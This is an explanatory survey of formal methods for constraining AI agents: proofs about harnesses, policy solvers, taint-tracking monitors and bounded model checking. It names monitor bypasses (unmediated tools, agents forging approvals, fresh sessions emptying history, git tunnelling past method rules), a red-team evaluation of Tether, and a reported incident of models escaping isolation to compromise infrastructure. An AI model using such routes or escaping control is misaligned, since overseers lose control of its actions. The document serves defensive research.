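It takes an expert a long time to write two transition systems, a policy and a refinement proof for each new agent, so Moon and Varshney automated most of this work with a seven-phase pipeline of language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification and the proof. When a check fails, the pipeline may repair only the proof file.

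A model that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does. If a harness sends every transfer the agent requests, and the specification permits every such transfer, the proof will succeed even though the harness blocks no transfers. Moon and Varshney therefore put an information barrier around the step that writes the safety property. That step receives a description of the interface and a template for the property, but no code. They express this as zero mutual information between the property and the code, given the interface description and the weights of the model that writes the property.

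The equation is correct but guarantees less than it seems to. It takes the model's weights as given, and the model may have seen PocketFlow's code in training, because the code has been public since 2024. In addition, the interface description comes from an earlier phase that explored the code.

Each specification then has to pass three gates. First, Dafny must parse and type-check it within 30 seconds. Second, the pipeline removes the content of the invariant and the lemmas, and this version must fail verification, because a specification it could satisfy would impose no real requirements. Third, a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and that version must fail too.

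Moon and Varshney tested the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. All the specifications passed the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model had more code to read.

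One of the four runs nevertheless produced a rule that restricted nothing. The document agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields for file paths and tool calls, not for documents. With the barrier in place, the model treated each document as a tool call and checked it against the list. Without the barrier, it left the tool-call field unused because documents did not fit it. The record of tool calls was therefore always empty, so the rule that every recorded call must be on the list was always true.

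This specification passed all three gates. Moon and Varshney report the failure in detail and propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something the agent can do. Until a pipeline includes that check, somebody has to read the specification and work out what it protects. Success on two small agents is also weak evidence that the pipeline would work on a large one.

### What the proof takes for granted

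The trusted base includes the policy, the relations that link the two systems, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. It also includes complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It does not include the model, its prompts or its training.

The theorem covers only the Dafny description of the harness, which leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Concurrency could matter a great deal to the payment company. Suppose each approval is good for one payment and the model orders the same payment twice at once. If the harness checks both orders before marking the approval as used, both payments go out. For this reason, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked proofs about defences against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, requires the monitor to decide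 one request at a time.

Complete mediation is the assumption most likely to fail, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an unmediated browser as one example of how. The paper also requires that the model be unable to write to any source the monitor trusts. If the payment company accepted approvals by email and the agent could send mail from the manager's account, the agent could get a false approval into the log through a permitted action. The harness would then make the payment without violating its policy.

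Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. For the typed interface, this follows from the theorem. They say the same of the match between the formal description and the running system, because it is a property of deterministic code. This second claim is less convincing, because a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in the surrounding software, even though the flaw exists whichever model is running. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026 its models, while undergoing cybersecurity evaluations, got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the same incident from inside OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning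 and collaboration* (2026).

Moon and Varshney advise pairing the proof with sandboxing, and the operating system can block some ways of bypassing a harness.

### A universal guarantee about part of the agent

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by strength. Empirical guarantees come from tests, distributional ones bound the probability of failure over a stated distribution of inputs, and universal ones hold in every case. Their theorem is universal in that it covers every sequence of typed actions, but it is conditional on the trusted base and restricted to rules about actions, arguments, events and state. It excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation by design, because they depend on what the agent's text means.

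The ranking is therefore sound for one rule at a time, if the trusted base is correct, but misleading as a ranking of what a company knows about its agent. Tests can reveal faults the theorem does not cover, such as giving suppliers false reasons for late payment. Moon and Varshney present their method as a complement to others and leave to future work a theorem combining a universal guarantee about actions with a distributional one about text.

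In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm attacks can do through an agent's text alone. Their guard checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, and they proved that its decisions match a separate definition of what the policy means. Attacks on customer-service and travel agents that aimed only to corrupt the written reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the guard and 30.2% with it. Across all the domains they tested, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, but it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from the wording of the replies, such as a misstated bill or a request for passport details under a false pretext.

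### Tools that accept any command

A typed policy works well when an action's arguments determine its effect. The call transfer(p, a) names a payee and an amount, both of which the harness can interpret. Coding agents usually have a broader tool, run(command), which passes any text to the operating system. The harness can inspect the command but cannot in general determine its effect, since the command may start an arbitrarily complex program.

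The policy's author must therefore either allow arbitrary commands and guarantee almost nothing about their effects, or reject them all and prevent a coding agent from doing most of its job. Moon and Varshney concede that, for a general command tool, the guarantee covers only the use of the tool itself. Sankar and colleagues chose rejection. Their guard blocked 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine, including 2,728 general shell commands.

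Developers can replace the broad tool with several narrow ones, such as read_file(path) and run_tests(). But some narrow tools allow more than their names suggest. If the agent wrote the tests, run_tests() executes the agent's own code, so it needs a sandbox as much as run(command) would.

Narrow tools also take work to specify. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean for 43 tools in retail, airline and telecom customer service. A language model helped draft them, and people corrected them by hand. This much work is manageable, and it suggests that policies can cover far more than PocketFlow's four types of action. It does not show whether a full refinement proof would scale as well, which Moon and Varshney regard as the next test of their method.

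### A harness that refuses everything

A harness that rejects every action satisfies the soundness theorem, because M can always match a rejection and no rejection breaches the policy. Moon and Varshney tested whether the proofs succeeded and whether the compiled harness blocked forbidden actions. They did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

Sankar and colleagues measured this on two benchmarks, with very different results. The first, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. Without the guard, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with a version that told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the guard refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%, a significant drop.

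On the second benchmark, DTap, which tests agents with planted attacks, the researchers let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Booking a trip or placing a trade requires changing a record, so the guard blocked these tasks. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection a company would get if it let its agents do ordinary work.

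Permissions can also be strict without blocking the job. The payment rule as first written allowed five payments on one approval. In LEANGUARD, an approval covers one exact call and works once. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents with a verified core in Lean, offers the same kind of approval. To make approvals single-use for the payment agent, M would remove a pair from the approved set as it sent the money.

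Both systems use up the approval before the tool runs, so the agent cannot reuse it even when the outcome of the attempt is unknown. If the bank's connection drops halfway through a transfer, the agent cannot pay the supplier twice on that approval, though the supplier may have to wait while a manager finds out what happened.

Shivakumar and colleagues show that when permissions can be used up, loosening one can block legitimate work. Suppose an agent has two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once, and the harness uses the earliest one on its list that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B, though it can now delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

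Agenra therefore treats safety and the preservation of existing work as separate properties. When a company changes a policy, Lean can check that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed is still possible under the new one, if the tools return the same results. Of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote as tests, the checks certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. A change can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send a confidential report's summary twice. The check also does not show that the model will do the permitted work, which the company can find out only by running the agent.

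## OpenShell, AgentCore and Tether: proving what an agent's permissions allow

Agenra checks whether a changed policy still allows everything the old one did. Security reviewers usually worry instead that a changed policy may allow something it should not. An SMT solver can settle this without running the agent, because a permission policy translates almost directly into a logical formula.

### Asking a solver about a policy

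A request to a web server has a few fields: the server's name (the host), a method (GET to read, POST to submit) and a path on that server. A policy is then a formula over these fields that is true for exactly the requests it allows. Suppose the payment agent works with a company server at pay.example, and the company sets a maximum policy that no later change may exceed:

Max(r) = host = pay.example ∧ ( method = GET ∨ ( method = POST ∧ path = /approvals ) )

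The agent may read anything on the server and may submit new requests for approval. Midway through a job it needs to add a comment to one of those requests, so it proposes a wider policy:

New(r) = host = pay.example ∧ ( method = GET ∨ ( method = POST ∧ path starts with /approvals ) )

To find out whether New allows anything that Max forbids, a reviewer gives the solver the formula

New(r) ∧ ¬Max(r)

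where ¬ means "not". Max already allows every GET request to this server, so only a POST request can satisfy the formula, which reduces to

host = pay.example ∧ method = POST ∧ path starts with /approvals ∧ path ≠ /approvals

The solver returns values that make this true, such as the path /approvals/417/grant. If managers record their decisions at that address, the new policy would let the agent approve its own payments. The formula doesn't describe what the address does, so a person still has to recognise the danger, but they now have a specific request to look at.

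Suppose the agent instead proposes to read only paths that start with /invoices and to submit only to /approvals. Max allows both kinds of request, so the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible paths.

The query concerns one request at a time, so it needs no model of the agent and avoids the state explosion that hampers model checking. For the same reason, it cannot express a rule about order, such as "approval before transfer".

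The technique predates language-model agents. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes earlier proofs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) about policies for rented servers, user permissions and file storage. For example, a proof can establish whether a storage policy lets anyone outside the company read a file. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a newer reason to use solvers. AI agents now write policies themselves, and an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests but get other inputs badly wrong. Google therefore released a framework that uses Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to prove properties of policies written in its Common Expression Language.

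### OpenShell: can data leave, and can the agent write?

OpenShell, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs each agent in a sandbox and uses the operating system's kernel to limit the agent's access to files and network connections. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests. It also holds the agent's real access keys and attaches them only to requests that pass.

OpenShell's policy prover, which also uses Z3, mainly checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write to something that its policy was meant to make read-only. The second check is harder than it looks because network rules work at different layers. A rule at the connection layer names a host and a port, while a rule at the application layer can also name a method and a path. Suppose a policy lets an agent read from GitHub's web interface and blocks every method that changes data. If the policy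 also lets the program git connect to github.com, an agent whose access key permits writing can still upload code, even though each rule works as designed. Git sends its own protocol through the encrypted connection, so the rules about methods never apply.

The prover therefore has to model programs and access keys as well as network rules. *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, by the developer zredlined, says the first version covered the capabilities of programs, the scopes of GitHub keys, routes by which data can leave, and ways around write restrictions. Planned additions include messaging services such as Slack, tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools, and reasoning across several sandboxes. Reasoning across sandboxes matters because two agents with permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous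 together, for example if one can read secrets and pass them to another that can reach the internet.

Agents on long jobs often need permissions that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page presents the prover as a source of evidence for the people and AI systems that review requests for them. The prover either proves that the "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's boundary or returns a concrete action that exceeds it.

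The word "modeled" matters because a prototype of the maximum-policy check returned "unsupported" for policies with deny rules, conditions on query parameters, ranges of network addresses or controls on MCP tools. If the prover ignored a deny rule in New, it would treat New as more permissive than it is and, at worst, raise a false alarm. Ignoring a deny rule in Max would be dangerous, because Max would seem to allow requests that the company had forbidden, and the solver could then approve a policy that allows them too. The cautious answer "unsupported" avoids both mistakes but leaves a person to review the policy.

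In November 2026, Raman announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an open policy language from AWS. One reason was that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Another was that Cedar offers a path to rules about sequences of actions.

### AgentCore: proofs about single requests, checks on sequences

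AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against the customer's policies before the call reaches the tool. A Cedar decision depends only on the current request, so a solver can analyse the policies in advance. It could prove, for example, that no policy lets a junior employee's agent order a transfer.

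In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which also take earlier events into account. Companies write them in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. One example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the past hour. The payment rule would look much the same. In simplified notation:

permit transfer(p, a) when a ≤ 10,000 or, within the past 24 hours, approve(p, a) returned "approved"

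This differs slightly from the original rule, which had no time limit. Dogwood conditions in AgentCore can look back at most 24 hours, so an approval given on Friday afternoon would not cover a payment on Monday. The time limit may be an improvement for a payment system.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis does not support temporal conditions. AWS can therefore offer proofs in advance about who may call which tool with which arguments, but not about rules on ordering, cumulative spending and approval. The gateway blocks calls that break these rules at run time, but Cedar's tools cannot prove beforehand that the rules block everything they should.

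This matters because temporal rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a spending cap of $5,000. Two policies that differ by one word give different results. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. A policy that adds up requested transfers rejects the third.

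An example rule for single-use approvals in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* appears to have the same weakness. It treats an approval as used once a transfer has completed, so two transfers sent in quick succession could both pass before the first one completes. Replacing "completed" with "requested" would not fix the rule, because the history includes the request being decided, and every transfer would then block itself. A safer rule would count the transfers requested since the approval and allow only the first. LEANGUARD and Agenra avoid the problem by using up the approval before the tool runs.

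The gateway also keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can get an empty history by starting a new session. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore "not a security control against a determined caller", and a spending cap has the same weakness. The approval rule is less exposed, because an empty history contains no approvals and the gateway refuses the transfer. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a post introducing the feature, nevertheless calls the protections "tamper-proof regardless of model behavior". That is true of any rule only under complete mediation, and of spending caps only if the harness also sets the identifier and the model cannot change it.

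### Tether: watching what a command does

The LEANGUARD guard rejected general shell commands because it could not determine their effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent run them. It first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data. Meanwhile, a proxy holds outgoing network requests. From this record, Tether infers a list of simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy. If they comply, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It cannot take back a network request it has already let through, even if a later step in the same command breaks a rule.

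In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the file with the inventory, and then uploads the file again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, even though the two commands are identical.

Tether tells them apart with labels. Each file has a confidentiality level, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second label for whether its contents are trusted. The agent's working memory has labels too, which Sistla and colleagues call its taint. Writing x ⊔ y for the more restrictive of two labels, the main updates (leaving out a term for the destination folder) are:

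copy(f, g): label(g) becomes label(f)

read(f): taint becomes taint ⊔ label(f)

A rule can then permit an upload of file f to an outside site only if taint ⊔ label(f) is Public. Copying the inventory makes the report Sensitive, so the second upload fails. It would still fail if the agent routed the data through temporary files, because every copy keeps the label.

Dogwood stores past events but no labels, so its rules must list every route the data might take. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, that takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, and none of them would catch a chain of five. A company could instead block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that would also block files unrelated to the inventory.

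Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved two groups of theorems. The first group covers the engine under any policy. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, rule order makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged. The second group covers the 24-rule policy from their experiments and includes seven invariants that hold for runs of any length. Two of these are that Secret data never enters the agent's memory if none was there at the start, and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

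The proof of the first invariant uses induction, so a few rules cover runs of any length. Only two actions raise the taint, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. If the taint is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is therefore still at most Sensitive afterwards. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, which is safe because Lean checks each step. Where no proof exists, the language model can search for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant.

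These theorems cover only the actions Tether infers from system calls. The evidence that it infers the right ones comes from testing. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, and if Tether misses one, the copy keeps a label that is too low. Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the monitor's decision with the correct one. They also had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team fixed gaps such as untracked hard links (second names for the same file). Even 150 independent rounds without a success would be consistent with a success rate of up to 2% per round.

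### Accuracy and cost

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each action. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a hidden harmful task.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
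| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a checker that can interpret content, for instance because the agent plants malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases. Tether can catch these only with a cruder policy that blocks such operations outright, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that policy.

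The 4.7% false-alarm rate is probably lower than a company would see on new work, because a language model drafted the main policy and refined it over several rounds, partly based on the policy's performance on benchmark runs. The comparison with Auto Mode is also closer than the totals suggest. On LinuxArena, the larger benchmark, Auto Mode with Tether's policy caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

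Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, which a company might well want to know about. Another 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files, often by commands that search every file on the machine. Tether can detect that a command opened a secret file, but not whether the agent used anything from it. Because attacks are rare, false alarms would outnumber real ones in practice. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a monitor with Tether's error rate would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stops.

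Sistla and colleagues give no figure for delay. They report that the tool they used to record system calls slowed their experiments, and they suggest faster replacements.

Other systems restrict what the agent can run so that they don't have to infer its effects. Kiteworks' *Runtime Policy Enforcement for Agentic AI Systems* describes AWS's Rex, released in May 2026, which accepts only scripts in a small language with no direct access to the operating system. A library checks each operation against a Cedar policy before it runs. AWS's Strands Box has its own command shell, which records the files that each built-in command reads and writes. Sistla and colleagues point out that it keeps no such records for other programs, such as the archiving tool tar. Tether can follow ordinary Linux programs, but it sometimes assumes a flow of data that did not happen.

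None of this would enforce the payment rule. Tether's network actions include a file and a host but no amount, so its policy treats a transfer of 90,000 dollars the same as a transfer of 90 dollars. The payment company would need a check on tool calls to enforce the approval rule, and something like Tether to keep its files from leaking.

### A correct engine can enforce a wrong policy

A proof about a policy engine establishes that the engine applies the policy faithfully, including any mistakes in the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee for its own monitor, FORGE, does not cover unsafe actions that the policy itself permits.

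Small mistakes are easy to find in published examples. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500. A solver could find this mismatch by searching for a refund that the description allows and the code refuses, and it would return exactly $500. Someone would first have to translate the description into a formula, though, and could make a mistake there too.

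AWS's post on temporal policies contains more serious errors. It sets out seven requirements for an agent at a private bank and gives code for each. One requirement removes the agent's power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The code does the opposite, permitting trades only when there has been no contact in the past 15 minutes. The code for a $60,000 cap on trading adds up a cost attached to price lookups instead of the value of trades. The rule for large trades accepts any unused approval without checking that it matches the trade. It also looks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's input, so an agent that can call that tool can approve its own trade.

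The post also writes its conditions on trading as separate permits, although the bank wanted all of them to hold. In Cedar and Dogwood, one applicable "permit" is enough to allow a request unless a "forbid" overrides it. Under the published code, even a perfectly verified engine would therefore let an agent make a trade of any size, without approval, once the adviser had been away for 15 minutes.

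Simple tests would have caught several of these errors. The post includes tables of expected decisions. In one table, the gateway should allow a trade three minutes after the adviser's last contact and deny one after twenty minutes. Running those two cases against the code would have exposed the reversed rule.

Tether's invariants are a stronger check on the same kind of mistake. An invariant such as "Secret data never enters the agent's memory" is much easier to review than 24 interacting rules. If somebody reversed the rule on reading secret files, the proof would fail. The invariants still depend on the labels people give to files at the start. If a company labels its payroll file Public by mistake, the agent can upload it to an outside site while all seven invariants remain true.

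## Bounded model checking of agent software

The solver queries behind OpenShell and AgentCore check one request at a time, so they cannot find faults that take several steps to appear. In bounded model checking, the solver checks a whole run. Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced the method in 1999, and chip designers adopted it quickly. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) reports that most of the relevant companies were using it alongside older methods within three years.

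### A bug that takes three steps

Suppose the payment harness stores approval as a single yes/no flag. When a manager approves any request, the flag becomes "yes", and from then on the harness sends every large transfer the model orders. To keep the example small, let there be two suppliers, A and B, and let every transfer be large. A state then has four parts:

- waiting: the supplier whose request is with the manager, or none
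- flag: yes or no
- approved: the set of suppliers the manager has approved
- paid: the supplier paid in the latest step, or none

The harness keeps only the flag and the waiting request. The engineer adds the other two parts because the payment rule refers to them.

The formula I(s) describes the starting state, in which nothing is waiting, the flag is "no", and nobody has been approved or paid. T(s, s′) is true when one of these steps leads from s to s′:

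- request(p): waiting becomes p, and paid becomes none.
- approve: this step needs a waiting request. The waiting supplier joins the approved set, the flag becomes "yes", and waiting and paid become none.
- pay(p): this step needs the flag to be "yes". Paid becomes p.

T leaves p open, so the solver may choose either supplier at every step. A state is a breach, B(s), if paid is a supplier outside the approved set. For runs of at most two steps the formula is

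I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ( B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ B(s₂) )

The last bracket is the negated property, which requires a breach somewhere in the run. No values satisfy this formula. A payment needs the flag, the flag needs an approval, and an approval needs a request, so the earliest possible payment is the third step. For k = 3 the engineer adds one more copy of T and the term B(s₃), and the solver finds a solution:

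| State | Step just taken | Waiting | Flag | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | none | none | no | nobody | none |
| s₁ | request(A) | A | no | nobody | none |
| s₂ | approve | none | yes | A | none |
| s₃ | pay(B) | none | yes | A | B |

The solution shows every step leading to the bug. Engineers usually start with a bound of k = 0 and raise it one step at a time, so the first counterexample they find is also a shortest one. Simulated scenarios with one supplier each would never reveal this bug, however many the tester ran.

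Bounded model checking can also refute some liveness properties. In a model with finitely many states, an infinite run that never does the required thing can take the form of a finite path that loops back to an earlier state, and the solver can search for such a loop. For the rule "every approved supplier is eventually paid", the solver immediately finds a loop in which the agent keeps requesting approval for supplier A after A has been approved. Engineers normally exclude such loops with a fairness assumption, which requires that an action that stays possible eventually happens (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026, *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*). This is reasonable for a computer that will sooner or later deliver a message, but for a language model it assumes most of what the company wanted to find out, namely whether the model will eventually make the payment.

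### Getting past the bound

Suppose the programmer repairs the harness so that it keeps its own list of approved suppliers and pays only those on the list. The solver finds no breach at k = 3, 4 or 5, and the programmer wants to know when to stop increasing k.

Every finite model and property has a completeness threshold, a number of steps such that if no breach occurs within them, none can occur later. For a simple safety property, the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state is enough. The payment harness is small enough to calculate this number by hand. Approving all n suppliers takes 2n steps, and one more request and one payment lead to the remaining states, for a total of 2n + 2. With two suppliers, a clean result at k = 6 is therefore a proof for runs of any length, while twenty suppliers require k = 42.

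The threshold is rarely this easy to find in real systems. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes the obvious upper limit on it as exponential in the number of bits in the state. With twenty suppliers, the approved set alone takes twenty bits, so the limit is over a million steps, although 42 would be enough. A solver can compute a better estimate by looking for the longest path that never repeats a state, but that path can also be far longer than necessary. If the harness keeps a log that grows forever, it has infinitely many states, and no finite number of steps can reach them all.

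Another way past the bound is k-induction. The base case is an ordinary bounded check of the first k − 1 steps. The inductive step drops the starting condition and asks the solver for any k compliant states in a row followed by a breach:

¬B(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ)

If neither formula has a solution, the system can never reach a breach. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) describes a version that also checks, at each k, whether the search has reached the completeness threshold.

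The inductive step fails for every k on the repaired harness, even though the harness is correct. Since s₀ can now be any state, the solver picks one that the harness never reaches, where the harness's list contains B but the manager has approved nobody. The agent repeats a request k − 1 times without a breach, and then pays B. The engineer excludes such states by adding the invariant that the harness's list always equals the set of suppliers the manager has approved. This is true at the start, when both are empty, and every approval adds the same supplier to both. With this invariant, induction succeeds at k = 1 for any number of suppliers. A deductive proof of the harness would use the same invariant. Finding the right invariant is often the hard part, and *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) describes a tool that generates invariants automatically and keeps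 refining them.

### Why the method suits the harness and not the model

The transition formula for the payment harness fits in a few lines. A formula for the language model would have to include billions of learned numbers and repeat the whole calculation for every word fragment the model reads or writes, which no solver can handle. The checker therefore lets the solver choose any tool calls, just as a havoc command allows any value in a deductive proof. If the solver finds no violation, that result holds for any model, up to the bound. However, a counterexample may depend on calls that the actual model would almost never make, and judging how likely those calls are requires probabilities.

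If the payment agent deals with 20 suppliers and 100 possible amounts, it can order 2,000 transfers at each step, so ten steps allow 2,000¹⁰ runs, or about 10³³. Checking them one by one at a billion runs a second would take more than 10¹⁶ years. A solver can rule out many runs at once. For example, no payment is possible while the flag is "no", and this one deduction removes all 2,000 transfers. The solver can still run out of time or memory, because the worst case remains exponential.

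In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) wants to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or using the network. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Treating all calls with the same capability as one symbol makes it feasible to list every sequence of calls in a short session. Ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else give 11⁸ sequences of eight calls, about 210 million. The paper's worked example, however, covers sessions of 100 calls by a skill with three capabilities, which the solver Z3 checks in seconds. The published software includes no solver and lists sequences by default, so its default method could not reproduce the example, which would require listing 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10⁶⁰. The simplification also discards the arguments of each call,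 so it would miss the bug in the payment harness, which consists entirely of a wrong argument.

Bounded checking can improve simulated tests as well. In *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a company's procedures and writes the checks that decide whether an agent passes a scenario. Separately, it writes a transition system that describes what the procedures allow. A solver then looks for a short trace that passes the checks but breaks the procedures, or one that follows the procedures but fails a check. Suppose a purchasing manual forbids ordering a monitor that is already in stock. If the checks omit this rule, the solver produces a trace in which the agent orders the monitor and still passes. The team built 285 tasks in six domains this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. The solver finds only disagreements between the checks and the transition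 system, so if the language model misreads a rule the same way in both, the test will contain the mistake.

### BMC-Agent: language models propose, a solver decides

For the payment example, an engineer wrote T by hand. Tools such as CBMC can derive it from C code, but large programs are too big for one formula, and most functions have no specification to check them against separately. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) presents BMC-Agent, which was built to deal with both problems. Language models propose a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for every function and choose the bounds and the kinds of error to look for. A bounded model checker then checks whether each function satisfies its contract.

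One of the paper's examples is a function that reads four bytes from a memory address without checking that four bytes are there. The language model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which the address is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. None of the function's callers can produce that situation, so instead of reporting a bug, BMC-Agent proposes a stricter precondition, that four readable bytes exist. A solver checks that the known callers satisfy it. CBMC can then verify the function, and it uses the contract in place of the function's code when it checks the callers.

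Most of the work goes into deciding which counterexamples are real. BMC-Agent reruns each one using the real code of the functions that the checked code calls, then works upwards through the callers to see whether any could supply the bad input. A language model writes a small program to trigger the fault, and BMC-Agent runs it. Finally, a language model judges whether the fault could occur in the deployed system.

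Sun and colleagues ran this process on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines written with much help from language models. The checker produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which BMC-Agent grouped and filtered into 43 possible bugs. People reading the source code confirmed 21 of them, so about half the final reports were false alarms. An earlier system that relied on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver did much worse, with 20 of 120 reports confirmed. BMC-Agent cost an estimated 15 cents per function.

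The results on established software are more impressive. In 29 Linux driver tasks with a known reachable error, CBMC alone reached the error in 10, while BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC engine, reached it in 18. The team also sent 42 fixes to Linux developers, who had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. In eleven other projects, the team confirmed 68 defects, 51 of them in projects that a public service already tests continuously with generated inputs.

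BMC-Agent has been tested on operating systems, compilers and libraries. An agent's harness is ordinary software too, so the approach should carry over in part. However, BMC-Agent derives preconditions partly from what the known callers do, which is unsafe for the function that receives the model's tool calls. If every call in the existing code happens to name an approved supplier, the inferred precondition might require an approved supplier, and the checker would then ignore calls that name an unapproved one, which are the calls it needs to examine. Sun and colleagues warn about the same problem with functions that outsiders can call.

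The other concern is the type of bug BMC-Agent finds. On VibeOS, nearly all its confirmed findings were arithmetic or memory errors. It confirmed none that involved a broken agreement between functions or steps in the wrong order, while the earlier system found six. The payment harness with the single flag has no arithmetic or memory errors, so BMC-Agent would probably miss its bug unless somebody supplied the approval rule. The Linux fixes are somewhat encouraging because several correct the order of events after a failure, such as switching off a device's clock when the device has failed to go to sleep. A "verified clean" verdict is still only as reliable as the inferred contract.

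### Claude formalises an agent toolkit

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise parts of the code of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's widely used harness for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Race conditions are timing faults, like the double payment on one approval, and the PocketFlow proof does not cover them.

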